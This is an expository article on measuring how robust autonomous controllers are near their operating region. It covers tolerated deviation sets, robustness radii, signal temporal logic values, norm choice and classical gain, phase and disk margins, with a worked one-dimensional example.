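# Measuring how robust an autonomous controller is around its operating region

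## What it means for a controller to be robust near its operating region

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by repeatedly taking measurements, computing an action and applying it. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots and the neural networks that move walking robots are all controllers. Engineers call a controller autonomous when it works without a person correcting each action. A controller is robust to the degree that it still meets its requirement when conditions differ from those it was built for. For example, a drone may carry a heavier camera than its designers assumed, fly into a gust, or read its height from a sensor that has drifted.

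*Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes robustness as sustained performance when the environment or the task changes. It adds that robustness is a matter of degree. An evaluator therefore needs a numerical measure. Several kinds are in use, and some have much stronger evidence behind them than others.

### The controller and the system it steers

The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. The controller turns the state into an action, the action changes the state, and the new state leads to the next action. The controller and the physical system together form the *closed loop*. Robustness is a property of the closed loop, because the same controller can be safe on one vehicle and dangerous on a heavier one.

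The *nominal point* is the set of conditions for which engineers designed or trained the controller. The *operating region* is the set of states and conditions around that point in which the controller is meant to work. A *deviation* is any change from the nominal point. It can be a change in the system itself, such as a heavier load, or a *disturbance*, which is an outside force such as wind. The *requirement* is the property that every run must satisfy, such as a car staying in its lane.

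Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, consider a simulated four-wheeled car that must stay between two boundaries without exceeding a set speed. The simulator has two adjustable numbers, one that scales the steering command and one that scales the speed command. At the default values, the trained controller keeps the car inside the boundaries. At some other values, the same controller makes the car behave erratically and eventually cross a boundary.

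### The example used throughout

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show the methods at work, and small enough to check by hand. The state x measures how far the system has strayed from its target, x = 0, and it obeys

dx/dt = a·x + u + d.

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance. The number a sets how quickly x moves away from zero when the controller does nothing. Nominally a = 1 and d = 0, so without control an error grows, and larger errors grow faster. The controller applies u = −2x, which pushes against the error with twice its size, but the motor limits u to between −1 and 1. Runs can start anywhere with |x| ≤ 0.8, and every run must keep |x| ≤ 0.9.

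| Term | In the example |
|---|---|
| State | x, the signed distance from the target |
| Controller | u = −2x, cut off at −1 and 1 |
| Nominal point | a = 1, d = 0 |
| Operating region | starts between −0.8 and 0.8, under nominal conditions |
| Deviations | another value of a, or a d other than 0 |
| Requirement | x stays between −0.9 and 0.9 for the whole run |

In a nominal run from x = 0.8, the formula gives −1.6, which the limit cuts to −1, so x changes at the rate 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, towards the target. Once x falls below 0.5, the limit no longer matters. The rate is then x − 2x = −x, and the error shrinks smoothly towards zero. Runs that start at negative x behave the same way with the signs reversed. Every nominal run therefore meets the requirement, because x never gets further from the target than where it started.

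If the system instead starts at x = 1.1, the formula gives −2.2, but the limit again allows only −1, so x changes at a rate of 1.1 − 1 = +0.1, away from the target. After one unit of time x is about 1.27, after two about 1.74, and after three about 3.0. At exactly x = 1, drift and push cancel, so the system does not move. Beyond 1, no other controller would do better with this motor, because −1 is the strongest push available. Without the limit, u = −2x would bring the system back from any starting point.

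The requirement is stricter than recovery. At x = 0.95 the nominal rate is −0.05, so the system would still return, but a run that reaches this point has already exceeded its limit of 0.9.

Real machines share this feature. Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, states as a general fact that an unstable system with limited control can be made stable only locally. In simulations shown in the article of the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, small commands produced orderly responses. Larger commands reached the limit on how fast the control surfaces could move, and increasing them very slightly beyond that point made the aircraft diverge. Stein also discusses a prototype of the Swedish JAS-39 that crashed on landing in February 1989. He cautions that the official findings were still outstanding, but relays press reports that blamed the behaviour of the control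 laws at the surfaces' rate limits rather than faulty hardware.

### Learned controllers

An engineer can write a controller such as u = −2x by hand. A *learned controller*, or policy, is usually a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers from data or simulated trials.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts in a simulator and collects a numerical reward at each step, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, gives the objective as the expected value of the sum of γᵗ·rₜ over a run, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a factor that usually makes later rewards count for less. For the system above, a designer might choose the reward −x². This reward doesn't include the limit of 0.9, and a policy could score well on average even if an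 occasional run exceeds that limit. Zhang and colleagues make the more general point that engineers find it hard to express requirements as rewards, and that some requirements, such as stopping within the next three seconds, cannot be converted directly. The policy also depends on how accurately the simulator models the real system.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record pairs of state and expert action and fit a policy network to them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes training as minimising the discrepancy between the policy's actions and the expert's, averaged over the demonstrations. The expert may be a person or another controller that is accurate but slow to compute. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) names speed as a core motive for copying such controllers,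 since the network is often much faster and takes the same time at every step.

Cloning the example controller would mean fitting a network to state-action pairs such as (0.3, −0.6) and (0.7, −1). Nominal runs start within 0.8 of the target and move inwards, so the recordings would contain no pairs from further out, and no data would directly constrain the network's output at x = 0.85. One slightly wrong action can carry the system into such a state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the main limitation of behaviour cloning as small errors that accumulate and lead the robot to unfamiliar states. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in the closed loop.

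An evaluator can analyze the controller u = −2x from its formula. With a large network, the evaluator can often do little more than run the policy and record what happens, which rules out some measurement methods and means others take a lot of computation.

### A distance, a set or a probability

Control theorists long treated stability as a yes-or-no question of whether the closed loop returns to its target after a small push. *Approximate Stability Radius Analysis and Design in Linear Systems* (2024) presents the stability radius, a numerical measure, as the answer to that shortcoming.

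The demand for such numbers grew out of disappointments in the 1970s with linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the most admired design method of the time, which produced the optimal controller for an assumed model of the system and its noise. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a design study in which such a controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. They date the turn from optimality to robustness to 1975 and credit E. J. Davison with bringing the word "robust" into control theory a year later. In 1978 John Doyle showed by a simple counterexample that the method's safety margins could be vanishingly small. In 1981 George Zames introduced what became H-infinity control, a theory built around the worst case. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, writes that one of Zames's motives was to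 emphasise uncertainty about the physical system, but warns against taking any starting date too seriously, since "robustness has always been the point of feedback". *Stability radii of linear systems* (1986) introduced the stability radius in two versions, real and complex.

The stability radius of a stable system dx/dt = Ax, where x is a list of numbers and A is a matrix, is the size of the smallest change Δ to A for which A + Δ is no longer stable. *Approximating the Real Structured Stability Radius with Frobenius Norm Bounded Perturbations* (Guglielmi, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2017) defines it more generally, for systems with output feedback. That definition specifies two choices that the radius alone doesn't show: the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of Δ, and whether Δ may contain complex numbers or only real ones.

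The *robustness radius* extends the idea to any requirement by measuring the distance from the nominal point to the nearest deviation that breaks the requirement. In the example, it is how far *a* can rise above 1 before some run that starts within 0.8 passes 0.9. Zhang and colleagues justify looking for failures close to the nominal point because small deviations are more likely to occur, and designers do not expect a controller to survive arbitrarily large ones.

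A single distance does not show how a controller's tolerance varies between conditions. A robot might cope with 40 per cent more load but fail at 5 per cent less friction, and if both are measured on the same percentage scale, its radius cannot exceed 5 per cent. An evaluator who needs to know about the load needs a set instead. This may be the tolerated set, which contains every deviation in conditions under which the requirement still holds, or it may be a set of starting states. The *region of attraction* contains all the states from which the closed loop returns to its target, and Stein tells engineers to verify that the worst disturbance they expect cannot drive the system out of it.

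The remaining kind of answer is the *failure probability*, the chance that a run breaks the requirement when its conditions are drawn from a stated distribution. In the example, that distribution would specify how often d takes each value, and the failure probability would be the share of runs that go past 0.9. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls this estimate important for acceptance and certification.

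A controller can have both a small radius and a low failure probability, because the nearest deviation that breaks it may be a combination of load, friction and wind that almost never occurs. Failures can also be frequent when the radius is fairly large, if the conditions that cause them are common. The survey lists a task between measuring the radius and estimating the failure probability, which is to search for the most likely failure, using a probability model instead of distance to compare failures.

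### Proof, search and samples

The same number can rest on different kinds of evidence. A proof shows that the requirement holds for every run in a stated set, under a stated model of the system. It often uses a *certificate* such as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every run. *Falsification* searches for a run or a deviation that breaks the requirement, usually with an optimiser that chooses each new trial based on earlier results. Sampling draws conditions at random from a distribution and counts the failures. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups falsification and failure-probability estimation under sampling-based failure analysis and treats formal methods separately.

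A proof can give a lower bound on the radius, and a search for failures can give an upper bound. Suppose a delivery robot must not tip over, and the only deviation is extra load. If a proof shows that it stays upright with any extra load up to 2 kg, the nearest failure lies beyond 2 kg, so the radius is at least 2 kg. If it tips over in a simulation with 5 kg, the nearest failure is at 5 kg or less, so the radius is at most 5 kg. A stronger proof or a better search might narrow this range. If the two bounds meet, they give the exact radius.

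A search that finds no failures changes neither bound. Ten thousand trials below 5 kg without a fall may make an evaluator more confident that the radius is close to 5 kg, but the proven bound stays at 2 kg because the trials may all have missed a combination of load and starting state that causes a fall. This limitation applies to linear systems as well as neural networks. Guglielmi and colleagues state that their algorithm for linear systems is guaranteed to find only upper bounds on the real stability radius, although they report that it works well in practice.

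For learned controllers, the lower bound is usually harder to obtain. Zhang and colleagues consider it intractable to compute exactly which deviations a reinforcement-learning policy tolerates when the policy is a black box and the system is partly random. They therefore start from an estimate of the tolerated deviations and search within it for one that breaks the requirement. They count a deviation as breaking the requirement if even one run under it does, however improbable that run is. An evaluator who samples accepts a weaker standard and can estimate how rare failures are under the chosen distribution without knowing where the nearest one lies.

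Each bound applies only to the system on which it was obtained. If a proof about a model gives a lower bound of 2 kg and the real robot tips over with 1.5 kg, the upper bound is below the lower one. The proof may still be correct, but the assumption that the model describes the robot has failed, so the 2 kg figure holds only for the model.

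## Choosing the operating region, the deviations and the requirement

Before calculating robustness, an evaluator has to decide which states and conditions belong to the operating region, which deviations to consider and in what units, and what counts as a failure. These decisions can affect the result as much as the controller does. In the example system, changing only the units and the rule for measuring distance raises the robustness radius from 0.11 to 0.25.

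### The operating region

Makers of automated vehicles call the operating region an *operational design domain* (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft UN technical regulation would also require manufacturers to describe speed limits, lighting and other road users. A UN forum approved global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One draft regulation is still pending and, under a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30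 July, will be treated as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

Automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space, has one of the smaller ODDs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps its speed at 30 km/h and lets the manufacturer set a lower limit to suit the parking area. The manufacturer also picks the relevant test scenarios from a list, while the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios from within the ODD. Several tests place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. On that wording, a car with weaker sensors could face an easier test, unless another rule sets a minimum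 size. Readers therefore need to know the object's size to interpret a pass.

An ODD also needs a rule for conditions that nobody listed. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in the OpenODD standard. Restrictive mode excludes all unlisted conditions from the domain, and permissive mode includes them. The description of the example system doesn't mention sensor delay, so a failure caused by a late measurement counts against the controller only in permissive mode.

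Listing a range for each condition separately can include combinations that cannot occur. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) removes such combinations for VerticalCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. It uses physical constraints and dependencies between parameters, among other steps, to shrink the space to be checked by roughly 60 per cent, and reports losing no safety-relevant combination. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the whole ODD from recorded data, whereas experts have traditionally written it by hand early in development. Recorded data already contain the dependencies, but they can't show whether the controller would cope with a condition that nobody has recorded.

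Under European aviation rules, the data that cover an ODD should have two properties. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) calls them completeness, meaning that the data span all combinations of conditions, and representativeness, meaning that they follow the distribution specified for the ODD. An evaluator looking for the nearest failure mainly needs completeness, since a rare combination may cause that failure. Estimating a failure probability also requires representativeness. The same paper notes that most existing work addresses completeness.

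For learned controllers, the boundary of the ODD may not match that of the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a key challenge. Suppose an operator defines the region of the example system as "disturbances up to 0.3". A disturbance of 0.3 can move x from 0.8 to 0.85 in about 0.4 time units. The system is then still inside its stated region but outside the training data of a network cloned from nominal runs.

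### The deviations

Zhang and colleagues use parameters to represent disturbances, changes in the system itself, observation errors in the sensors, and actuation errors such as inaccurate steering. An evaluator should also consider faults, such as a motor losing part of its strength, and timing, because a controller that acts on old measurements can keep pushing after the system has passed its target.

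The 2022 EU regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of some intended behaviour of a component or system. In its "failure scenarios", a part has failed and the vehicle may or may not keep the minimum level of safety. For a robustness measure, a failed part is a deviation, and the run counts as a failure only if it breaks the requirement.

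Deviations also differ in how they vary over time. A deviation in mass usually stays constant for a whole run, while wind changes from moment to moment. In the example, a is constant during a run, and d may vary in any way as long as |d| ≤ w, so d can even be a steady push in the worst direction. This demanding assumption affects the result considerably, as the calculation below shows.

### The requirement as a formula

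*Signal temporal logic* (STL) expresses requirements such as "x stays between −0.9 and 0.9" as formulas that a program can check on a recorded run. The simplest formula is an inequality μ(s(t)) > 0, where s(t) is the list of recorded values at time t and μ is a function of them. Longer formulas combine inequalities using "not", "and" and "or", together with the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

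STL also assigns each formula a number on a given run, the *STL robustness value* ρ. A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list the rules for computing it:

| Formula | Value of ρ |
|---|---|
| μ(s(t)) > 0 | μ(s(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values (min) |
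| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values (max) |
| always φ, over an interval | the lowest value of φ in the interval (inf) |
| eventually φ, over an interval | the highest value of φ in the interval (sup) |
| φ until ψ, over an interval | for each time in the interval, the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value up to then; of these results, the highest (sup of min) |

Inf and sup are versions of minimum and maximum that also work when a run approaches its extreme value without reaching it.

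In the nominal run from x = 0.8, the state is 0.80 at the start, 0.46 after one time unit, 0.17 after two and 0.06 after three. The requirement is "always (0.9 − x > 0 and 0.9 + x > 0)". The rule for "and" takes the smaller of 0.9 − x and 0.9 + x at each moment, which equals 0.9 − |x|. This gives 0.10, 0.44, 0.73 and 0.84 at the four times. The rule for "always" takes the lowest value, so ρ = 0.10.

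Suppose the system must also come within 0.1 of its target at some point in the first three time units. The value of |x| < 0.1 at each moment is 0.1 − |x|, which rises from −0.70 to 0.04 over that period. "Eventually" takes the highest of these values, 0.04. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives min(0.10, 0.04) = 0.04, which is positive, so the run satisfies both. With a deadline of two time units, the second requirement's value would be −0.07 and the run would fail.

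Because "and" takes a minimum, the units of measurement affect the result. Zhang and colleagues' simulated car must stay within limits on its sideways position and its speed, so its STL value is the smaller of a length and a speed. Converting the speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies the speed margin by 3.6 and can change which margin is smaller. The sign of the STL value stays the same, but its size means little unless someone has chosen a sensible scale for each margin.

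Despite its name, the STL robustness value does not measure how large a deviation the controller tolerates. Zhang and colleagues called it the "STL satisfaction value" in their 2023 paper to distinguish the two. In the example, with a = 1.24 the run from 0.8 still moves inwards, so its value is 0.10, the same as under nominal conditions. With a = 1.26 the same run moves outwards and eventually passes 0.9. The STL value at the nominal point therefore does not show how much a can change before the run moves outwards.

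The requirement also includes the length of the run. With a = 1.3 and no disturbance, the system needs about 1.1 time units to go from 0.8 to 0.9, so a test that stops after one time unit would pass it. That test would raise the largest acceptable a from 1.25 to about 1.31 with no change to the controller.

### The tolerated set

Zhang and colleagues define the tolerance of a controller using these values. They write δ for a list of parameter values, M^δ for the system with those parameters, π for the policy and φ for the formula. The controller tolerates δ if every run of M^δ under π has a non-negative STL value. Its tolerance is the maximal set Δ such that

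ρ(φ, σ, 0) ≥ 0 for every δ in Δ and every run σ of M^δ under π.

Here ρ(φ, σ, 0) is the STL value of the run σ, evaluated from its start. This maximal set is the tolerated set.

The words "every run" make this a strict standard. If gusts followed a normal distribution, a gust of any size would be possible, and the tolerated set would be empty for almost any physical system. An evaluator can avoid this by bounding the gusts or by accepting a small probability of failure. Zhang and colleagues leave the probabilistic version to future work.

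For the example, the deviation is the pair (a, w) and the nominal point is (1, 0). Consider a run at x = 0.8 with the disturbance pushing outwards at full strength. The motor pushes back with −1, so x changes at the rate 0.8a + w − 1. If this rate is zero or negative, no run can cross 0.8, and by symmetry none can cross −0.8, so the requirement holds. If the rate is positive, x grows, which makes the rate larger still, and the run eventually passes 0.9. For positive a, the tolerated set is therefore

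0.8a + w ≤ 1.

The tolerated set doesn't depend on the limit being exactly 0.9. Under a steady worst-case disturbance, a run that passes 0.8 also reaches 0.9, so tightening the limit to 0.85 would leave the set unchanged.

Similar reasoning gives the furthest tolerated value for other deviations, each taken alone with everything else at its nominal value:

| Deviation | Nominal value | Furthest tolerated value |
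|---|---|---|
| Drift rate a | 1 | 1.25 |
| Disturbance bound w | 0 | 0.2 |
| Strongest push of the motor | 1 | 0.8 |
| Constant sensor error, either sign | 0 | 0.45 |

The limit of 0.9 does matter for the sensor error. If the sensor reads 0.45 too low, the controller pushes too weakly and the system drifts towards x = 0.9, where it would settle. The effect of a delay is harder to work out, because the action then depends on earlier states as well as the present one.

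The figures in the table do not all hold at the same time. At a = 1.25 the controller has no reserve, so any steady outward disturbance breaks the requirement. The disturbance bound of 0.2 is also for a disturbance that may last indefinitely. From x = 0.8, a single gust of 0.3 takes about 0.69 time units to move the system to 0.9, so the controller tolerates the gust if it ends before then. An evaluator who knows that gusts are short could add their duration as a parameter and would find a larger tolerated set.

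### Gaps and dents in the set

The tolerated set in the example has a straight edge and is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Zhang and colleagues warn that tolerated sets can be non-convex or even "non-continuous", meaning that they can consist of separate pieces.

The set of deviations a controller tolerates can be non-convex when two deviations multiply each other's effect. Suppose a delivery robot tips over once the weight of its load times the load's height exceeds 2 kg·m. It can then carry 4 kg at a height of 0.5 m, or 1 kg at 2 m. The midpoint between these loads, 2.5 kg at 1.25 m, gives about 3.1 kg·m, so the robot falls over, and testing only the two endpoints would miss this failure.

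Resonance can split the set of tolerated deviations in two. Suppose a drone carries a load on a rope through gusts that arrive at a steady rhythm. The longer the rope, the more slowly the load swings, and at some length its swing matches the rhythm of the gusts. The swing then builds up and the drone may lose control. If it does, the tolerated rope lengths form two separate intervals, one below that length and one above it.

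The robustness radius is the distance to the nearest failure, so it leaves out any part of the tolerated set beyond that point. If the drone's nominal rope is shorter than the resonant length, the radius stops at that length, even if longer ropes would also work. This is sensible where conditions drift gradually, because the drone would have to pass through the failing range to reach the safe lengths beyond it. An operator who swaps ropes can skip the failing range, so the whole tolerated set would be more useful to them.

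### Norms and units

To get a radius from the set 0.8a + w ≤ 1, an evaluator needs a *norm*, a rule that combines a change in a and a disturbance w into one distance. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, √((a − 1)² + w²). The maximum norm takes the larger of |a − 1| and w, and the sum norm adds them.

At the nominal point, 0.8a + w is 0.8, which is 0.2 below its value at the edge. The Euclidean distance to the edge is 0.2/√(0.8² + 1²) = 0.156. In the maximum norm it is 0.2/(0.8 + 1) = 0.111. In the sum norm it is 0.2/1 = 0.2, because the shortest path to the edge in that norm changes only the disturbance.

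All three calculations treat a change of 1 in a as equal to a change of 1 in w, with no particular justification. Suppose a typical gust at the site has a strength of 0.1, and the evaluator uses that as the unit for w, so that v = w/0.1. The edge becomes 0.8a + 0.1v = 1, and the Euclidean radius rises to 0.2/√(0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.248.

| Norm | Radius, w in original units | Nearest edge point (a, w) | Radius, w in typical gusts | Nearest edge point (a, w in original units) |
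|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.156 | (1.098, 0.122) | 0.248 | (1.246, 0.003) |
| Maximum | 0.111 | (1.111, 0.111) | 0.222 | (1.222, 0.022) |
| Sum | 0.200 | (1, 0.2) | 0.250 | (1.25, 0) |

All six radii describe the same controller and the same tolerated set. The choice of units also determines which failure counts as nearest. In the original units, the Euclidean edge point combines a moderate change in a with a moderate disturbance, but in units of typical gusts it is almost entirely a change in a. An engineer trying to improve the controller might therefore work on a different problem depending on which row and column they read.

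Zhang and colleagues use a normalised Euclidean distance, and the normalisation can change which of two deviations is further from the nominal values. In their simulated car, the nominal turn and speed multipliers are 20 and 0.5. One deviation changes them to 16.566 and 0.409, and another changes them to 15.136 and 0.447. The normalised distances are 0.190 and 0.184, so the first deviation is slightly further away. Without normalisation, the distances would be about 3.4 and 4.9, and the second would be much further away because turn multipliers are larger numbers. Dividing each change by the multiplier's nominal value gives distances of about 0.25 and 0.27, which also puts the second further away.

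No scaling suits every purpose. Dividing by the nominal value expresses deviations as percentages, but fails for quantities like d whose nominal value is zero. Dividing by the size of a typical change makes the distance a rough guide to how unusual a deviation is, provided someone knows what is typical. The maximum norm is the easiest to turn into an instruction for operators, because it allows every deviation to reach the stated size at once. Readers cannot compare one radius with another without knowing the norm and scaling used for each. Where the set has a simple formula, publishing the formula lets readers calculate the radius they need.

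### Radius or volume

An alternative is to measure the size of the tolerated set. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) take a system built from separate modules, such as a detector followed by a planner, and change its input by an amount ε. They measure robustness by the size of the set of all ε for which the system's average cost stays below a threshold c. In practice, they lay a grid over a chosen range of ε and report the share of grid points in the set.

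They applied this to a baseline and two versions of an autonomous driving system's planner, one that tries to keep to its lane and one that tries to avoid other road users. The changes in the input were errors in another vehicle's recorded acceleration and steering rate. Under an overall driving cost, both lane-keeping designs scored 1.0, so every error in the range was acceptable. Under a cost that measured safety, the same two designs scored 0. The baseline scored 0.092 and 0.036. The two lane-keeping designs failed the safety threshold even without any error in the input, but a reader who saw only the overall cost would have chosen them.

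The measure can give a score of 0 to a design that performs well under nominal conditions. This happened in their other case, a system that detects vehicles on a runway from an aircraft's camera images. The tests made the images brighter or darker and scored each design for false alarms. One design had the lowest false-alarm cost on unchanged images, 0.032 against a threshold of 0.11, but still scored 0. A grid point counts only if a statistical model fitted to the test results gives at least 90 per cent confidence that the average cost is below the threshold. The model used 11 brightness levels, so the zero may well reflect uncertainty in the fit more than poor performance. An evaluator should check the nominal case before concluding from a zero that a design is fragile.

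The share of grid points tolerated also falls as the range under study widens, while the radius stays the same. In the example, the tolerated set covers 80 per cent of the rectangle with a between 0.8 and 1.2 and w up to 0.2, but only 31 per cent of the rectangle with a between 0 and 2 and w up to 1.

The volume is more informative than the radius when a system tolerates deviations better in one direction than the other. In the driving case, the acceptable sets under the overall cost tended to include negative steering-rate errors and exclude positive ones. Deglurkar and colleagues trace this partly to the module that predicts other vehicles' paths, which was more accurate for negative errors, perhaps because of biases in its training data. The radius would have been close to zero despite the tolerance for negative errors. Neither the radius nor the volume shows which direction the system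 tolerates, so a picture of the set was more useful than either number.

Deglurkar and colleagues' set also differs from a tolerated set as Zhang and colleagues define it, because an average below the threshold can include runs that fail badly. The method also assumes that the modules run once on a fixed input and that the resulting action doesn't affect the system's next input. They acknowledge this limitation and plan to extend the method to closed loops.

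### Changing little and still meeting the requirement

Some definitions of robustness concern how much a system's behaviour changes rather than whether it still meets a requirement. *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2023) defines two such properties. A program is *reliable* if a small change in its starting conditions worsens its behaviour by only a bounded amount from the start onwards. It is *adaptable* if the worsening is bounded after a certain time, whatever happens before then. A drone that returns to its path after a gust blows it off course may be adaptable without being reliable.

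One experiment tested a program that controls the water levels in three connected tanks, with deviations from the target level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For 100 sampled starting conditions that were worse than the original by at most 0.3, the difference in behaviour was at most 0.2 after 30 time steps and 0.05 after 50. These are the largest differences in a sample, so the true worst case could be larger.

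A system can perform much worse and still meet its requirement, or break the requirement after only a small change in behaviour. In the example, raising a from 1 to 1.2 more than doubles the time the system needs to get from 0.8 to 0.5, from 0.92 to 1.92 time units, yet every run still meets the requirement. But if a parking system drives at 29.9 km/h under a limit of 30, a 1 per cent error in its speed sensor could take it to 30.2 km/h, which breaks the limit even though its behaviour has hardly changed.

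A bound on the change in behaviour can still prove that the requirement holds if the nominal runs stay far enough from violating it. In the example, x stays within 0.8 in every nominal run, so if a deviation shifts x by at most 0.1 at every moment of every run, x stays within 0.9. But the bound has to apply to individual runs. Castiglioni and colleagues compare probability distributions, and two distributions can be close even when a few runs end up far from the nominal ones.

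## Computing margins from a model at the nominal point

When a system is linear, engineers can use its equations to calculate how much deviation it tolerates, often within seconds. Few real systems are linear, so engineers first replace the system with a linear model that is accurate near the nominal point. In the example, the linear model leaves out the motor's limit. It stays stable for any drift rate a below 2, whereas the tolerated set from the previous section stops at 1.25.

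### From the real system to a linear model

A system is linear if doubling every input and starting value doubles the whole response. *Linearisation* replaces each curve in the model with the straight line that touches it at the nominal point. Gravity pulls on an upright pendulum in proportion to sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical, and the linear model uses θ instead. That overstates the pull by 0.2 per cent at 0.1 radians, and by about 9 per cent at 0.73 radians (42 degrees).

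In the example, the command −2x stays within the motor's limit when x is close to 0. The linear model is therefore dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x for every x, as if the motor had unlimited strength.

To analyse a linear loop, engineers follow a sine wave once around it. The loop changes the wave's size and shifts its timing by amounts that depend on the frequency ω. The *loop transfer function* L(s), evaluated at s = jω where j is the imaginary unit, gives both changes. In the example, L(s) = 2/(s − 1), so a wave of frequency ω comes back 2/√(1 + ω²) times as large.

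Suppose the real loop differs from the model by a factor f, so that f·L replaces L, with f = 1 under nominal conditions. As f moves away from 1, the loop passes from stable to unstable when 1 + f·L(jω) = 0 at some frequency ω (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020, *An Introduction to Disk Margins*). A wave at that frequency returns unchanged after a trip around the loop, so the oscillation sustains itself. The classical margins measure how far f can move before this happens.

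### Gain, phase and delay margins

The *gain margin* is the range of positive real factors f for which the loop stays stable. For example, f could represent an actuator that is stronger or weaker than the model assumes. In the example, f changes the rate to x − 2f·x, so errors shrink when f is above 0.5. The loop therefore stays stable if it loses less than half its gain, and no increase makes it unstable.

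The *phase margin* is the angle by which a wave's timing can shift, with its size unchanged, before the loop becomes unstable. It depends only on the frequencies at which a wave comes back at its original size. In the example, this happens at ω = √3 (about 1.73), where L has an angle of −120 degrees. The loop becomes unstable at −180 degrees, so the phase margin is 60 degrees.

A time delay shifts fast waves by a larger angle than slow ones. The *delay margin* is the shortest delay that makes the loop unstable. In the example, it is 1.047 radians (60 degrees) divided by 1.73, or about 0.60 time units.

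Each of these margins measures tolerance to one kind of change, with the rest of the model assumed correct. Seiler and colleagues point out that real systems differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time. They give an example of a loop that tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 and has a phase margin of 45 degrees, yet becomes unstable after a small change in both. Hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this weakness. Computer optimisation over a rich class of controllers, such as neural networks, can improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes.

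### Disk margins

A complex factor f can represent both changes at once, since its size is the change in gain and its angle is the change in phase. The *disk margin* measures how large a disk of such factors the loop tolerates. For the *balanced* disk, which lets the gain rise and fall by the same ratio, the factors are

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), for all complex numbers δ with |δ| < α.

The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable under every factor in the disk. It equals 1 divided by the peak of |S(jω) − 1/2| over all frequencies, where S = 1/(1 + L) is the *sensitivity function*.

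In the example, S − 1/2 = (s − 3)/(2(s + 1)). Its magnitude peaks at 3/2 when ω = 0, so α = 2/3. The disk contains gain factors from 0.5 to 2 and, with the gain unchanged, phase shifts of up to 36.9 degrees.

Nothing fails at a gain factor of 2. The balanced disk has to grow in both directions at once, and it stops because its lower end has reached 0.5. A *skew* parameter σ lets the evaluator choose other disks:

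| Skew σ | Disk margin α | Gain factors covered | Phase shift covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 29.0° |
| 0 (balanced) | 0.67 | 0.5 to 2 | 36.9° |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 upwards | 60° |

All three rows describe the same loop. The loop is stable exactly when the real part of f exceeds 0.5, and at σ = 1 the disk grows to fill that whole half-plane. Seiler and colleagues consider the balanced disk reasonable when little is known about how the gain varies.

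The difference between the three measures matters more for another loop, L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). This loop stays stable if its gain alone rises by a factor of up to 3.6, or if its phase alone shifts by up to 29.1 degrees. The disk calculation also produces a factor that destabilises the loop by combining a 23 per cent rise in gain with a phase shift of about 23 degrees. Engineers can insert this factor into a more detailed simulation to see how the failure develops.

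The margin a loop needs also depends on frequency. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model used to design their controllers. The model is accurate up to 2 or 3 radians per second (on a rescaled frequency axis) and increasingly wrong above that, so a phase margin of 45 degrees might be enough for a slow loop on these drives but would be too little for a fast one.

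### Several deviations at once

A machine with several motors or sensors has several loops, and engineers sometimes test one at a time while keeping the others at their nominal values. This can greatly overstate robustness. Seiler and colleagues show this with a simplified model of a spinning satellite that has two control inputs. At either input alone, the satellite tolerates any positive gain factor and has a phase margin of 90 degrees. But it is unstable when one gain is 10 per cent too low and the other is 10 per cent too high.

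The reason is a product of the two errors. If the gains are 1 + e₁ and 1 + e₂, stability requires

1 + e₁ + e₂ + 101·e₁·e₂ > 0.

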